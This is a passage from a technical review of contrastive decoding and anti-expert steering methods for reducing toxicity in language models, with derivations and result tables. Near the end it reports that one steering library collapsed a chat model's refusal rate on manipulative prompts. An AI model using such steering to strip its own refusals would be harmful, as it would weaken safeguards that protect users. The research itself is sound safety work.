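A second test, on CrowS-Pairs, gave a similar pattern. CrowS-Pairs is a collection of paired sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in missing words, gave a higher score to the more stereotyped sentence in 65.5 per cent of pairs; an unbiased model would do so in 50 per cent. Self-debiasing lowered this to 61.7 per cent at λ = 10 and 58.8 per cent at λ = 50. A version of perplexity suited to such models rose from 8.6 to 8.8 at λ = 10 and 9.7 at λ = 50. The smaller coefficient thus gave more than half of the improvement with less than a fifth of the rise in perplexity.

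### Where the gains level off

Three settings are too few to show whether the benefit ever stops. Niu and colleagues tested DetoxiGen with nine coefficients, from 1 to 9, on 1,000 prompts, using GPT-2 Large and Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. The table shows the average maximum toxicity and perplexity of the steered text for every second coefficient.

| Coefficient α | GPT-2 Large: toxicity | GPT-2 Large: perplexity | Llama-2-7B: toxicity | Llama-2-7B: perplexity |
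|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.499 | 25.1 | 0.370 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 0.311 | 22.5 | 0.290 | 19.9 |
| 3 | 0.276 | 24.7 | 0.252 | 21.2 |
| 5 | 0.258 | 26.7 | 0.241 | 22.3 |
| 7 | 0.256 | 28.2 | 0.241 | 23.1 |
| 9 | 0.258 | 29.6 | 0.233 | 23.9 |

In GPT-2 Large, a coefficient (α) of 1 produces nearly four fifths of the total reduction in toxicity. Perplexity falls below that of the unsteered model, probably because the subtraction also concentrates probability on fewer words, much as a lower temperature does. It rises back above the unsteered level between α = 3 and α = 4. From α = 5 onwards, toxicity stays between 0.256 and 0.261 while perplexity keeps rising. Over the same range, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation varies between 10.8 and 12.8 per cent with no clear trend, and with 1,000 prompts the sampling error is about one percentage point. Niu and colleagues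 call 5 the tipping point for both models, although Llama-2's toxicity still falls slowly after it.

DetoxiGen's clipping rule helps to explain the plateau. The threshold for excluding a word falls from 2 times its base probability at α = 1 to 1.2 times at α = 5, but only to 1.11 times at α = 9. Raising α from 5 to 9 therefore excludes only the additional words that the persona makes 11 to 20 per cent likelier, and few of those are likely to be insults.

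For DExperts, Liu and colleagues varied α from 1.0 to 2.2 on 1,000 non-toxic prompts, found a smooth trade-off between toxicity and fluency, and chose 2.0. In the main test, on 10,000 prompts, this setting cut average maximum toxicity from 0.527 to 0.314 and raised perplexity from 25.5 to 32.4. They also steered the model towards positive or negative sentiment, using specialists trained on film reviews. They tried coefficients up to 3.4 in each direction and chose 3.2, because beyond that the same loss of fluency produced a smaller change in sentiment.

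*DESTEIN* (2024) is more pessimistic about these methods, arguing that text from logit-based schemes inevitably collapses once the steering passes some critical strength. The method it proposes instead, which alters the model's internal activations, also breaks down eventually, but only after toxicity has fallen to 0.030. "Inevitably" seems too strong, because DetoxiGen, which subtracts probabilities and keeps only words from the base model's nucleus, loses fluency gradually up to α = 9. Schemes without such a plausibility filter have much less protection against collapse.

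### When more subtraction makes answers less safe

In chat models, too much subtraction can reduce the safety gain itself. Zhong and colleagues varied ROSE's coefficient from −0.5 to 1.1 in steps of 0.2 on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model, and measured accuracy on CValues, a safety test. A negative coefficient adds the persona's logits instead of subtracting them. Accuracy rose steadily from −0.5 to 0.7, so adding the persona made answers less safe and subtracting it made them safer. At 1.1, accuracy had declined. The best setting was 0.7 for classification tasks like this one and 0.5 for free text.

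Zhong and colleagues attribute the decline to the disturbance of normal tokens. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since a coefficient above 1 reverses the ranking of the tokens on which the two prompts agree.

Zhao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with their optimised prompts. They tested two uncensored Llama models on three sets of harmful questions, and recommend a coefficient of 0.4 or 0.5. They argue that a small coefficient leaves unwanted tokens too likely, while a large one also suppresses the tokens needed for a good answer. Refusals are made of ordinary words, so making those words less likely could well make refusals less likely too.

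These values are much lower than the 2.0 that Liu and colleagues chose, mostly because of notation. The conversion from ROSE to anti-expert-only DExperts, α/(1 − α), also applies to Zhao and colleagues' formula.

| ROSE coefficient | Equivalent in anti-expert-only DExperts |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

The best settings therefore run from about 0.7 to 2.3 on the DExperts scale. The step from 0.7 to 0.9 in ROSE is far bigger than it looks. The 2.0 that Liu and colleagues chose is in this 0.7 to 2.3 range, but the models, personas and measures in these studies differ so much that some of the agreement may be chance.

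### Why ordinary words suffer

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are two harmless words. In anti-expert-only DExperts, the odds between them after steering are

$$\frac{\tilde p(a)}{\tilde p(b)} = \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}\left(\frac{p(a)/p(b)}{p^-(a)/p^-(b)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The bracket equals 1 if the base model and the persona have the same preference between the words. If their preferences differ by a factor of 1.5 for reasons unrelated to toxicity, steering shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5 at α = 1, 2.25 at α = 2 and 7.6 at α = 5. This happens at every position in the text. The damage to ordinary words therefore compounds as α rises, while the benefit levels off because an insult's probability cannot fall below zero.

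An extended version of the earlier example shows both effects. The text so far is again "Everyone agreed that he was a", but now four words can follow, including two insults. The crude persona nearly always writes "fool", which leaves little probability for the milder "bore".

| Next word | Base | Persona | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 40% | 10% | 60% | 61% | 52% |
| neighbour | 15% | 12% | 7% | 2% | 0.2% |
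| fool | 30% | 75% | 5% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| bore | 15% | 3% | 28% | 36% | 48% |
| Both insults together | 45% | 78% | 33% | 36% | 48% |

At α = 1 the subtraction removes most of the probability of "fool", and the total for insults falls from 45 to 33 per cent. Raising α further removes little more, because "fool" has almost gone. The harmless word "neighbour" nearly disappears too, while the probability of "bore" grows because the persona so rarely uses it. At α = 4 an insult is more likely than it was without steering. A plausibility filter would not help, since all four words are likely under the base model.

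The damage grows faster when the negative distribution differs from its reference in more irrelevant ways. Liu and colleagues compared the full version of DExperts with an anti-expert-only version, using the same large anti-expert and a coefficient of 2.0 for both. The anti-expert-only version had a perplexity of 52.0, against 32.4 for the full version, and its text was more repetitive. Its toxicity was also higher, at 0.352 against 0.314. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker performance to a less effective contrast.

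Turning the subtraction up too far similarly harms the performance of recent chat models, even when the persona is not toxic. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula of anti-expert-only DExperts, usually with the standard "You are a helpful assistant" as the negative prompt, to make the model follow its other instructions more firmly. On a test of instructions about format and length, all five models did better at α = 1 than without steering, but at α = 2 four of them did worse than without steering. When the researchers told the models to act as good students, accuracy on maths problems fell by 7.5 to 18 points between α = 0 and α = 2. Dong and colleagues recommend starting between 0.5 and 1.

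Tasks that need exact tokens seem to tolerate even less subtraction, since a wrong digit is more likely to ruin a calculation than an odd word is to ruin a story. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) contrasts a model's predictions with those of a weaker reference to improve its reasoning. One model, Ouro-1.4B, lost 8 points on a set of maths problems at a strength of 0.8 and 20 points at 1.0. It lost 10 and 22 points on a coding test at the same strengths.

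The damage to fluency and knowledge is not always large, however. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways to adapt Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to the toxicity that individual users tolerate. Steering with a prompted expert and a prompted anti-expert produced the most fluent text and preserved the most factual knowledge. It also brought the toxicity scores of the model's answers 28.9 per cent closer to those of the answers users preferred. The best method on this measure, which put instructions and examples in the prompt, brought them 47.4 per cent closer.

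### What limits the gain?

A coefficient multiplies the difference between the negative distribution and its reference. If the persona doesn't make an insult more likely, raising the coefficient won't suppress that insult. In the four-word example, self-debiasing would cut "fool" to less than half a per cent but leave the weight of "bore" unchanged. The two insults together would have a probability of about 22 per cent at both λ = 10 and λ = 100. Toxicity would level off, as it does in the DetoxiGen results, and only a persona that also made "bore" more likely could lower it further.

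A plateau can also occur without such gaps in the persona, for example when prompts are so hostile that the base model and the persona predict the same next words. One of the challenging prompts quotes a police report in which a man swears at a woman and begins a threat. GPT-2 XL continued it with a repeated threat to kill her, and self-debiasing at λ = 10 produced exactly the same text. If the base model gives the next word of a threat a probability of 0.95 and the persona gives it 0.99, the difference is only 0.04, and steering at λ = 10 lowers the word's probability only to 0.93. At λ = 100 it falls to 0.26, so a higher coefficient can help if the persona gives the word at least a slightly higher probability than the base model does. In schemes with a plausibility filter, however, the word may be the only candidate left, and then no coefficient helps. Hostile prompts probably matter less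 for DetoxiGen, whose main test used non-toxic ones.

Scoring errors could also keep measured toxicity high. After self-debiasing, GPT-2 XL completed one sentence with instructions for putting a semen sample in a glass tube. Perspective API scored this harmless text 0.79 for toxicity and 0.95 for sexual explicitness. Human annotators flagged only about half as many continuations as the API did. Even text that the API rates as harmless rarely scores zero. A continuation about a man who "has to deal with the consequences of his actions" scored 0.11. Average maximum toxicity uses the highest of 25 such scores, so it would stay well above zero even if the model never wrote anything offensive. Llama-2-7B's lowest value was 0.233, so a score at least that low is possible. But nobody knows how much of GPT-2 Large's 0.258 comes from text that a reader would call toxic.

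To separate these explanations, Niu and colleagues changed the anti-expert while keeping the coefficient at α = 5. GPT-2 Large had an average maximum toxicity of 0.254 with an anti-expert built on GPT-2 Large itself, and 0.340 with one built on the smallest GPT-2. Scoring errors and hostile prompts cannot easily explain that gap, since the steered model and the measure were the same. However, the coefficient sweep covered only anti-experts built on the steered model, so the smaller anti-expert might have done better at another coefficient.

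Dong and colleagues tested whether a model with a narrow role, such as a medical assistant, would refuse unrelated questions. They varied both the coefficient and the negative prompt, which was either the standard assistant prompt or a description of an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of its role. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Negative prompt and coefficient | Accepts relevant questions | Refuses unrelated questions | Refuses disguised unrelated questions |
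|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
| Standard assistant, α = 1 | 72.5% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
| Standard assistant, α = 2 | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% |
| Overly helpful assistant, α = 1 | 98.2% | 44.1% | 3.1% |
| Overly helpful assistant, α = 2 | 97.1% | 55.3% | 3.5% |
| Overly helpful assistant, α = 3 | 96.2% | 62.8% | 4.8% |

The more specific persona worked far better against plain unrelated questions. At α = 3 it reached about the same refusal rate as the standard prompt at α = 1, and the model still accepted nearly all relevant questions. It had almost no effect on disguised questions, which were written to trick the model into answering, and tripling the coefficient raised refusals by less than two points. The standard prompt did better on these, but by α = 2 it also made the model refuse more than half of the questions it was supposed to answer.

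## What makes a negative distribution a good one?

If a persona gives "fool" a probability of 0.80, that is a reason to suppress the word only if the model ordinarily gives it a lower probability. All the schemes therefore depend on comparing the persona's distribution with the model's ordinary one, and Bayes' rule gives this comparison an exact meaning.

### What the ratio measures

Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the base model's continuations of some text would be toxic. Among those continuations, the next word is $w$ with probability $p^-(w)$, and an ideal anti-expert would predict exactly these probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a toxic continuation once the model has chosen $w$ is

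$$P(\text{toxic}\mid w) = \pi\,\frac{p^-(w)}{p(w)}$$

A word therefore multiplies the chance that the text turns toxic by the ratio of its negative probability to its base probability. In the earlier example, "Everyone agreed that he was a", this ratio is about 2.7 for "fool", 0.2 for "kind" and 0.5 for "neighbour". If 30 per cent of all continuations would be toxic, the chance rises to 80 per cent after "fool" and falls to 6 per cent after "kind" and 15 per cent after "neighbour". A word that is equally common in toxic and ordinary text has a ratio of 1 and does not change the chance.

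Anti-expert-only DExperts divides each word's base probability by this ratio raised to the power $\alpha$. After normalisation, that is the same as dividing by $P(\text{toxic}\mid w)^\alpha$. The full version, with an ideal expert, multiplies by the odds against toxicity instead.

### Removing only the toxic share

The same reasoning shows what perfect steering would do. The base distribution is a mixture of toxic and harmless continuations, $p = \pi p^- + (1-\pi)p^+$, and solving for the harmless part gives

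$$p^+(w) = \frac{p(w) - \pi\,p^-(w)}{1-\pi} = p(w)\,\frac{1 - P(\text{toxic}\mid w)}{1-\pi}$$

Sampling from $p^+$ at every step would produce the base model's harmless text in the same relative proportions as the model already writes it. The next table compares this with subtraction in log space, again assuming that 30 per cent of continuations would be toxic.

| Next word | Base distribution | Chance of a toxic continuation after this word | Exact removal | Anti-expert-only DExperts, α = 1 |
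|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 0.50 | 6% | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| fool | 0.30 | 80% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| neighbour | 0.20 | 15% | 0.24 | 0.13 |

Exact removal keeps some of the probability of "fool", because a fifth of the continuations that begin with it are harmless. It also nearly preserves the balance between the harmless words. "Kind" was 2.5 times as likely as "neighbour" and becomes 2.8 times as likely, whereas log-space subtraction makes it 6.3 times as likely. The results differ because exact removal multiplies by the chance that a word is harmless, while log-space subtraction divides by the chance that it is toxic. If two safe words have toxic chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, exact removal multiplies their probabilities by 0.990 and 0.999 before normalising, which barely changes their ratio. Log-space subtraction at α = 1 multiplies the second word's probability relative to the first by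 ten.

DetoxiGen subtracts in probability space, and before clipping its formula is exact removal in another notation. Niu and colleagues do not derive it this way, but the algebra is short:

$$\frac{p - \pi p^-}{1-\pi} = p + \alpha\,(p - p^-), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

A coefficient of 1 is thus correct if half of all continuations would be toxic. Niu and colleagues chose 5, which corresponds to a toxic share of 83 per cent, far too high for GPT-2 Large on their non-toxic test prompts. Only 52 per cent of those prompts produced even one toxic continuation in 25, so at most 52 per cent of all continuations could be toxic. If all prompts carried the same risk, the toxic share would be about 3 per cent and the correct coefficient about 0.03.

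A weak persona could help explain why a coefficient of 5 works so well, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Suppose the anti-expert predicts like a toxic writer only a fraction $f$ of the time and otherwise like the base model. Its difference from the base distribution is then multiplied by $f$, so a coefficient of $\alpha$ has the effect of $\alpha f$, and a large coefficient can make up for a weak persona. But a coefficient of 5 would have the effect of 0.03 only if $f$ were below 1 per cent, which is unlikely for a model trained only on toxic comments.

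More probably, the high coefficient also removes words that are usually harmless. With a toxic share of 3 per cent, 92 per cent of the continuations that begin with "fool" would be harmless, and exact removal would lower the word's probability only from 0.30 to 0.28. DetoxiGen at α = 5 rules the word out. A developer may well prefer that, since losing a harmless "fool" does little harm and an insult may do a lot. The coefficient then reflects how cautious the developer is rather than how toxic the model is.

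### A coefficient that follows the text

The toxic share $\pi$ also changes as the text grows, because in the formula above each word the model writes multiplies it by that word's ratio. If the share starts at 3 per cent, "fool" raises it to 8 per cent. A next word with a ratio of 5 raises it to 40 per cent, and another with a ratio of 2 raises it to 80 per cent. The exact coefficient rises from 0.03 to 0.09, then to 0.67 and then to 4. If the model had written "kind" instead of "fool", the coefficient would have fallen to 0.006. A constant coefficient is therefore too strong for most harmless text and may be too weak once the text has become hostile.

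In *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) worked out the same point for image generators, which start from noise and remove it step by step. Ordinary negative prompting pushes the image away from the unwanted content with constant force, but exact removal requires a force proportional to $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current probability that the unfinished image will show it. They estimate $p$ by checking at each step whether the ordinary model or the negative one better predicts the image's next state, which is the image counterpart of multiplying by a word's ratio.

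In a one-dimensional test where they could calculate every probability, their method recovered the correct distribution and constant guidance failed completely. They warn that constant guidance may fail less badly in realistic settings with many dimensions. They also removed one class at a time from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At high levels of safety, for all four removed classes they report, their method kept the remaining classes better balanced and produced images closer to real ones than constant guidance did.

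Another experiment tested unrelated negative prompts on Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. For the prompt "English breakfast", a relevant negative prompt is "an egg", and an irrelevant one is the view of a skyline. With the irrelevant prompt, constant guidance still altered the picture, for example by changing a tea cup, while dynamic guidance switched off automatically. The experiment used only five prompts and did not check with an object detector whether the eggs were gone.

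A text version would need little extra computation, because the software already computes both probabilities for every word, but it would depend heavily on the persona. An anti-expert that mostly predicts comment-section slang would assign a low probability to well-spelled abuse, so the estimate of $\pi$ could drift towards zero while the text became more hostile. Koulischer and colleagues had a similar problem with images, where evidence against the unwanted class was much larger than evidence for it. They scaled the evidence down and added a small bias towards the unwanted class.

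In *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026) apply exact removal to language models that start with masked tokens and fill in many positions at once. Their coefficient is again the odds that the unfinished text comes from the unsafe part of the data. They assume this part is small, and recommend retraining the model where it is not. A coefficient of 5 would imply that the unsafe part is not small. In practice they subtract in log space, because the exact formula is right for a perfect negative distribution, but with an approximate one it can produce negative probabilities and it reduces the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

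### Fidelity and specificity

Real anti-experts differ from the ideal in more than one way. If $q^-$ is the distribution that an actual anti-expert supplies, its log-ratio to the base distribution has two parts:

$$\log\frac{q^-(w)}{p(w)} = \log\frac{P(\text{toxic}\mid w)}{\pi} + \log d(w) + \text{constant}$$

The factor $d(w)$ covers everything else that separates the persona from the model, such as its topics, slang, spelling or competence. A faithful persona gets the toxic part right, including less common insults. A persona is specific if $d(w)$ is nearly the same for every word. A perfect imitation of angry web commenters could be faithful without being specific, because its slang would make $d(w)$ vary between words.

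The three-word example shows how different faults affect each scheme. Each persona's probabilities are in the order "kind", "fool", "neighbour". The other columns give the probability of "fool" after steering, compared with 0.30 without it.

| Persona | Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | Anti-expert-only DExperts, α = 1 | ROSE, α = 0.5 | DetoxiGen, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0 |
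| Weak (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Unchanged (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Off-topic (0.10, 0.30, 0.60) | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The weak persona mixes one part competent persona with nine parts base model. It makes the right word more likely, but too little to have much effect at these coefficients. DetoxiGen at α = 5 would still reduce the probability of "fool" to 0.05. If the negative prompt changes nothing, only ROSE alters the output, because its built-in temperature of 2 makes the insult slightly more likely under sampling.

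The off-topic persona gives "fool" the same probability as the base model does, so it provides no information about the insult. It only shifts probability from "kind" to "neighbour". Self-debiasing penalises "neighbour", which makes the insult more likely. The other schemes make the insult less likely, but only because "kind" ends up with most of the probability.

This does not depend on the numbers chosen. In anti-expert-only DExperts, a word that is equally likely under the persona and the model always loses probability if the two differ on other words, because the words the persona makes less likely gain more than the words it makes more likely lose. This applies to harmless words as much as to insults. An unspecific persona can therefore lower a toxicity score without capturing anything about toxicity, while making the text narrower and odder, so a lower score alone is weak evidence that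 the imitation was good.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested how much irrelevant differences matter by using the same toxic prompt in two formulas. Plain subtraction shifted every token, while a one-sided version, like self-debiasing, penalised only the tokens that the toxic prompt made more likely. The models replied to 2,000 toxic messages from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The table gives the replies' toxicity, then their perplexity under the unsteered model.

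| Model | No steering | Plain subtraction | One-sided subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.288 / 13.5 | 0.208 / 12.7 | 0.201 / 11.1 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.264 / 22.9 | 0.183 / 32.4 | 0.170 / 22.9 |
| MPT-7B | 0.269 / 19.8 | 0.190 / 23.1 | 0.193 / 19.7 |

Toxicity was much the same under both formulas, but the one-sided version raised perplexity in none of the three models, even at a much higher strength. On the scale of anti-expert-only DExperts, its coefficient was 24, against 1.5 for plain subtraction. At 24, a word that the toxic prompt makes just 10 per cent likelier loses about 90 per cent of its weight. Much of the harm from plain subtraction therefore seems to come from words that the persona makes less likely, and those words have little to do with toxicity. When GPT-4 compared pairs of replies for toxicity and relevance, it chose the one-sided version only slightly more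 often, in 40 or 41 per cent of cases against 32 to 38 per cent for plain subtraction.

Yusuf and colleagues built the negative distribution from a library of unsafe texts, giving more weight to those that resemble the text in progress, and tested different libraries. On toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, the model MDLM produced unsafe text 38.4 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 32.6 per cent with a library drawn from RealToxicityPrompts itself, 32.8 per cent with one from ToxiGen (machine-written statements about minority groups), and 33.4 per cent with one from BeaverTails (questions and answers with safety labels).

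Those differences are small, but the side effects varied more. On harmless prompts, the ToxiGen library lowered the similarity between the model's text and the real continuations from 0.554 to 0.531, while the other two hardly changed it. In a second model, LLaDA, the unsafe share fell from 19.8 per cent to 14.8 with the matching library, but only to 17.6 with ToxiGen. The matching library was the best choice in both models.

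Yusuf and colleagues found a more worrying case in their tests on chat models. With a library of examples from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the refusal rate of LLaDA's instruction-tuned version on a set of manipulative prompts fell from 87.4 to 6.6 per cent. The share of harmful answers fell only from 4.6 to 4.2 per cent. Subtraction had changed something very different from harmfulness, unless the automatic judge of refusals was wrong, which they consider possible.

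Low fidelity can also occur when a model is able to produce the unwanted content. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shin, Na and colleagues, 2025) tested an image model trained to forget nudity. In one version, 72 per cent of images were safe both with and without a negative prompt, but 99 per cent were safe when a learned vector replaced the words of the negative prompt. Safety-trained chat models may have the same difficulty with negative prompts written in ordinary words.

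### How much toxic text does an anti-expert need?

The obvious way to improve a trained anti-expert's fidelity is to collect more examples. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on five amounts of text, from about 41,000 tokens to 10.24 million, and measured toxicity on 1,000 prompts. The smallest set contained about 650 comments, less than 0.4 per cent of their toxic data, and training on it took about three minutes. The resulting anti-expert reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.527 to about the level of GeDi, the best earlier method in their comparison, which scored 0.363. Training on more data reduced toxicity further.

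A few hundred comments may be enough to train an anti-expert, because GPT-2 already learned abusive language from its web training data. A developer with an unusual definition of harmful language could therefore train a custom anti-expert with little data.

Liu and colleagues reduced the expert's and anti-expert's data together. The improvement with more text could come from a more faithful toxic persona, a better model of polite comments, or a closer match between the two. The experiment therefore shows how much data the pair needs but doesn't isolate the effect of the anti-expert's fidelity.

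### Why the reference matters

Liu and colleagues' main comparison gives more evidence about specificity. All the methods in the table steer or retrain GPT-2 Large, and the prompts are the 10,000 non-toxic openings. The last column measures variety as the number of different three-word sequences in the continuations, relative to their length.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Variety |
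|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no steering | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Further training on clean web text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| Anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

GeDi also uses Bayes' rule. It runs a language model in a toxic and a non-toxic mode and calculates from the two how likely each next word is to make the text toxic. Liu and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities directly, which worked better here on both toxicity and fluency.

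Used alone, the non-toxic expert lowers toxicity only from 0.527 to 0.485 and makes the text much less fluent. Yet adding it to the anti-expert lowers toxicity and improves both fluency and variety. It probably helps mainly as a reference, because most of the irrelevant factor $d(w)$ cancels between two specialists trained on the same source. With the base model as the reference, nothing cancels, and the low probability that the anti-expert gives to ordinary web prose becomes a boost for words that commenters seldom use. A few such words dominating the text would explain the fall in variety from 0.85 to 0.73.

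The expert also adds information about polite writing, so the comparison doesn't test specificity alone. Both versions use a coefficient that Liu and colleagues chose for the expert and anti-expert together. A lower value might have suited the anti-expert-only version better, giving more fluent text with somewhat more toxicity.

Human readers confirmed the direction of the main result, though the difference was smaller than in the automatic scores. For 120 prompts, three annotators compared each pair of continuations. They judged the DExperts text less toxic than plain GPT-2's about 10 per cent more often than the reverse, and found the two equally fluent. A small gap is expected because most single continuations of a harmless opening are not toxic.

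The matched pair also worked on GPT-3 Ada, a model that neither specialist came from. It reduced Ada's average maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293 and its toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111. An anti-expert evidently doesn't have to resemble the model it steers, as long as it resembles its own reference.

### Avoiding one thing and aiming for another

Subtraction can only redistribute probability among words the base model might have written anyway. Liu and colleagues' sentiment tests, which used specialists trained on film reviews, show how serious this limit is. They selected 2,500 "negative" prompts, for which all 25 of GPT-2's continuations were negative, and tried to get positive ones. They also used 5,000 neutral prompts.

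| Method | Positive continuations of negative prompts | Positive continuations of neutral prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no steering | 0% | 50.0% | 29.3 |
| Subtracting the negative persona only | 4.4% | 60.7% | 46.0 |
| Positive expert writing alone | 43.8% | 79.8% | 64.3 |
| Positive expert and negative anti-expert | 36.4% | 94.5% | 45.8 |

Steering away from negative sentiment with the anti-expert alone made only 4.4 per cent of continuations positive, compared with 36.4 per cent for the expert and anti-expert together. Likewise, on prompts that nearly always led to positive text, subtracting a positive persona left 93.8 per cent of continuations positive, while using both models reduced this to 36.0 per cent.

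Liu and colleagues conclude that steering away from one sentiment gives too little guidance towards the other. In terms of exact removal, the unwanted share $\pi$ is close to 1 for such prompts, so removing the negative text leaves almost nothing, and that remainder is hard to estimate from two imperfect distributions. A positive expert can supply words that the base model gives little weight.

The gap may be partly due to steering strength, since the coefficient was 3.2 for the pair and 2.0 for the anti-expert alone. But the positive expert did well on negative prompts without any subtraction, so raising the anti-expert's coefficient would probably not have closed the gap entirely.

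Detoxification is usually an easier problem because most of the model's continuations of a harmless opening are already harmless, and it is enough to avoid the rest. A hostile opening is more like the negative prompts in the sentiment test. DExperts' toxicity results come only from non-toxic prompts, so they don't show how well the anti-expert-only version works on hostile ones.

### How does DetoxiGen manage without an expert?

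DetoxiGen has no matching expert, yet Niu and colleagues report lower toxicity and perplexity for it than for the DExperts pair. The DExperts results alone would suggest that a matching expert is nearly essential for fluent text. With GPT-2 Large, DetoxiGen's average maximum toxicity was 0.254 and its perplexity 27.5, against 0.314 and 32.4 for the pair. Its text was as varied as the unsteered model's. Its advantage is smaller for clearly toxic text, with 11.5 per cent of prompts producing at least one continuation above the 0.5 toxicity threshold, against 12.8 per cent for the pair. Much of the gain in the average must therefore come from lower scores for text that was not very toxic anyway.

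The reason may be that DetoxiGen's anti-expert shares its weights with the base model. Both anti-experts started from GPT-2 Large and learned from the same toxic comments, but Liu and colleagues' training could change all 774 million weights, including those that determine the model's grammar, knowledge and style. DetoxiGen keeps these weights frozen, and only the 100 virtual tokens in front of the text make the persona different from the base model. This limits how much the persona can differ in irrelevant ways, and the base model can serve as its reference. Niu and colleagues suggest that distributions from the same underlying model are more compatible, and their best results came from anti-experts built on the model they were steering.

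This also fits the GPT-3 result. DExperts compares the anti-expert with the expert, and both come from the same model. DetoxiGen compares the anti-expert with the base model, so the anti-expert needs to share the base model's weights. In both cases, the two distributions differ in little besides the unwanted behaviour.

The explanation remains a hypothesis. DetoxiGen also uses a different formula and coefficient from DExperts, and the formula probably accounts for some of its advantage, since Niu and colleagues found early on that subtracting probabilities worked better. The cap on the most favoured harmless words may also help. Testing DetoxiGen's persona in the DExperts formula, and the fully trained anti-expert in DetoxiGen's formula, would separate these causes. Niu and colleagues also report the same DExperts figures that Liu and colleagues had published, which suggests that the two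 systems were never run side by side.

DetoxiGen's persona might even be less faithful than a fully trained one, because with only 128,000 adjustable numbers it may capture fewer kinds of abuse. As the calculation with the diluted persona showed, a higher coefficient can compensate for a persona that is weak but points in the right direction. But it also multiplies any irrelevant differences between the persona and the model, so it can't compensate for those. For schemes that subtract from the base model directly, specificity may therefore matter more than the strength of the imitation.

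### Using a persona to write training text

Two recent methods use subtraction to prepare text and then train other models on it. This allows another test of the negative distribution, because researchers can repeat the training on text prepared the same way but without the persona.

In *UNIDETOX*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) trained a toxic version of GPT-2 XL on about 25,000 examples of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They then generated text by favouring words to which the ordinary model gave a higher probability than the toxic one did, with a plausibility filter to keep the text coherent, and trained other models on it. This could work because training on the highest-scoring texts changes the model in approximately the opposite way to training on the hate speech.

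As a control, the researchers also trained the models on plain samples from GPT-2 XL. The table gives the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 for prompts about physical and mental disability, which the hate-speech training did not cover. The scores come from Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, so they cannot be compared with Perspective API scores.

| Model | No detoxification | Training on plain GPT-2 text | Training on UniDetox text | Anti-expert-only DExperts |
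|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

A toxic persona trained on hatred of some groups also helped to suppress hostility towards another, which suggests that fidelity doesn't require examples of every target. The persona accounted for only part of the improvement, since plain GPT-2 text, used as a control, produced half of it in Falcon-7B, though almost none in LLaMA2-7B.

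The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes a model, also makes the persona's contribution uncertain. The results in the table come from the higher of two rates. At the lower rate, UniDetox text reduced the three probabilities only to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.45, hardly better than plain text. Lu and colleagues report the control at a single setting, so the higher rate may explain some of the apparent advantage. The stronger training also reduced LLaMA2-7B's variety from 0.45 to 0.27 and its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge from 41.7 to 36.3 per cent.

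The text UniDetox generated was slightly less toxic than plain GPT-2 text, but both scored below 0.01 on average. The political slant changed far more. A classifier labelled 51 per cent of the plain samples as left-leaning and 23 per cent as right-leaning, compared with 45 and 30 per cent of the UniDetox samples. Lu and colleagues present this as a welcome reduction in bias, but it could equally be a sign of poor specificity. Hate speech about race, gender and religion mentions those subjects constantly, so subtracting it may push the text away from the subjects as well as the hatred, and left-leaning writing may discuss those subjects more often.

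*Detoxification for LLM* tries to limit such side effects with soft contrastive decoding, which penalises only the tokens a toxic model prefers by the largest margins. A 3-billion-parameter model rewrites hate speech into harmless text with a similar meaning, while a small toxic model supplies the negative distribution. GPT-2 XL then trains on the rewritten text. The ablation compares rewriting with and without the penalty. The toxicity columns again give the probability that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic.

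| Training text for GPT-2 XL | Toxicity, groups in the hate-speech data | Toxicity, disability | Similarity of rewritten text to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
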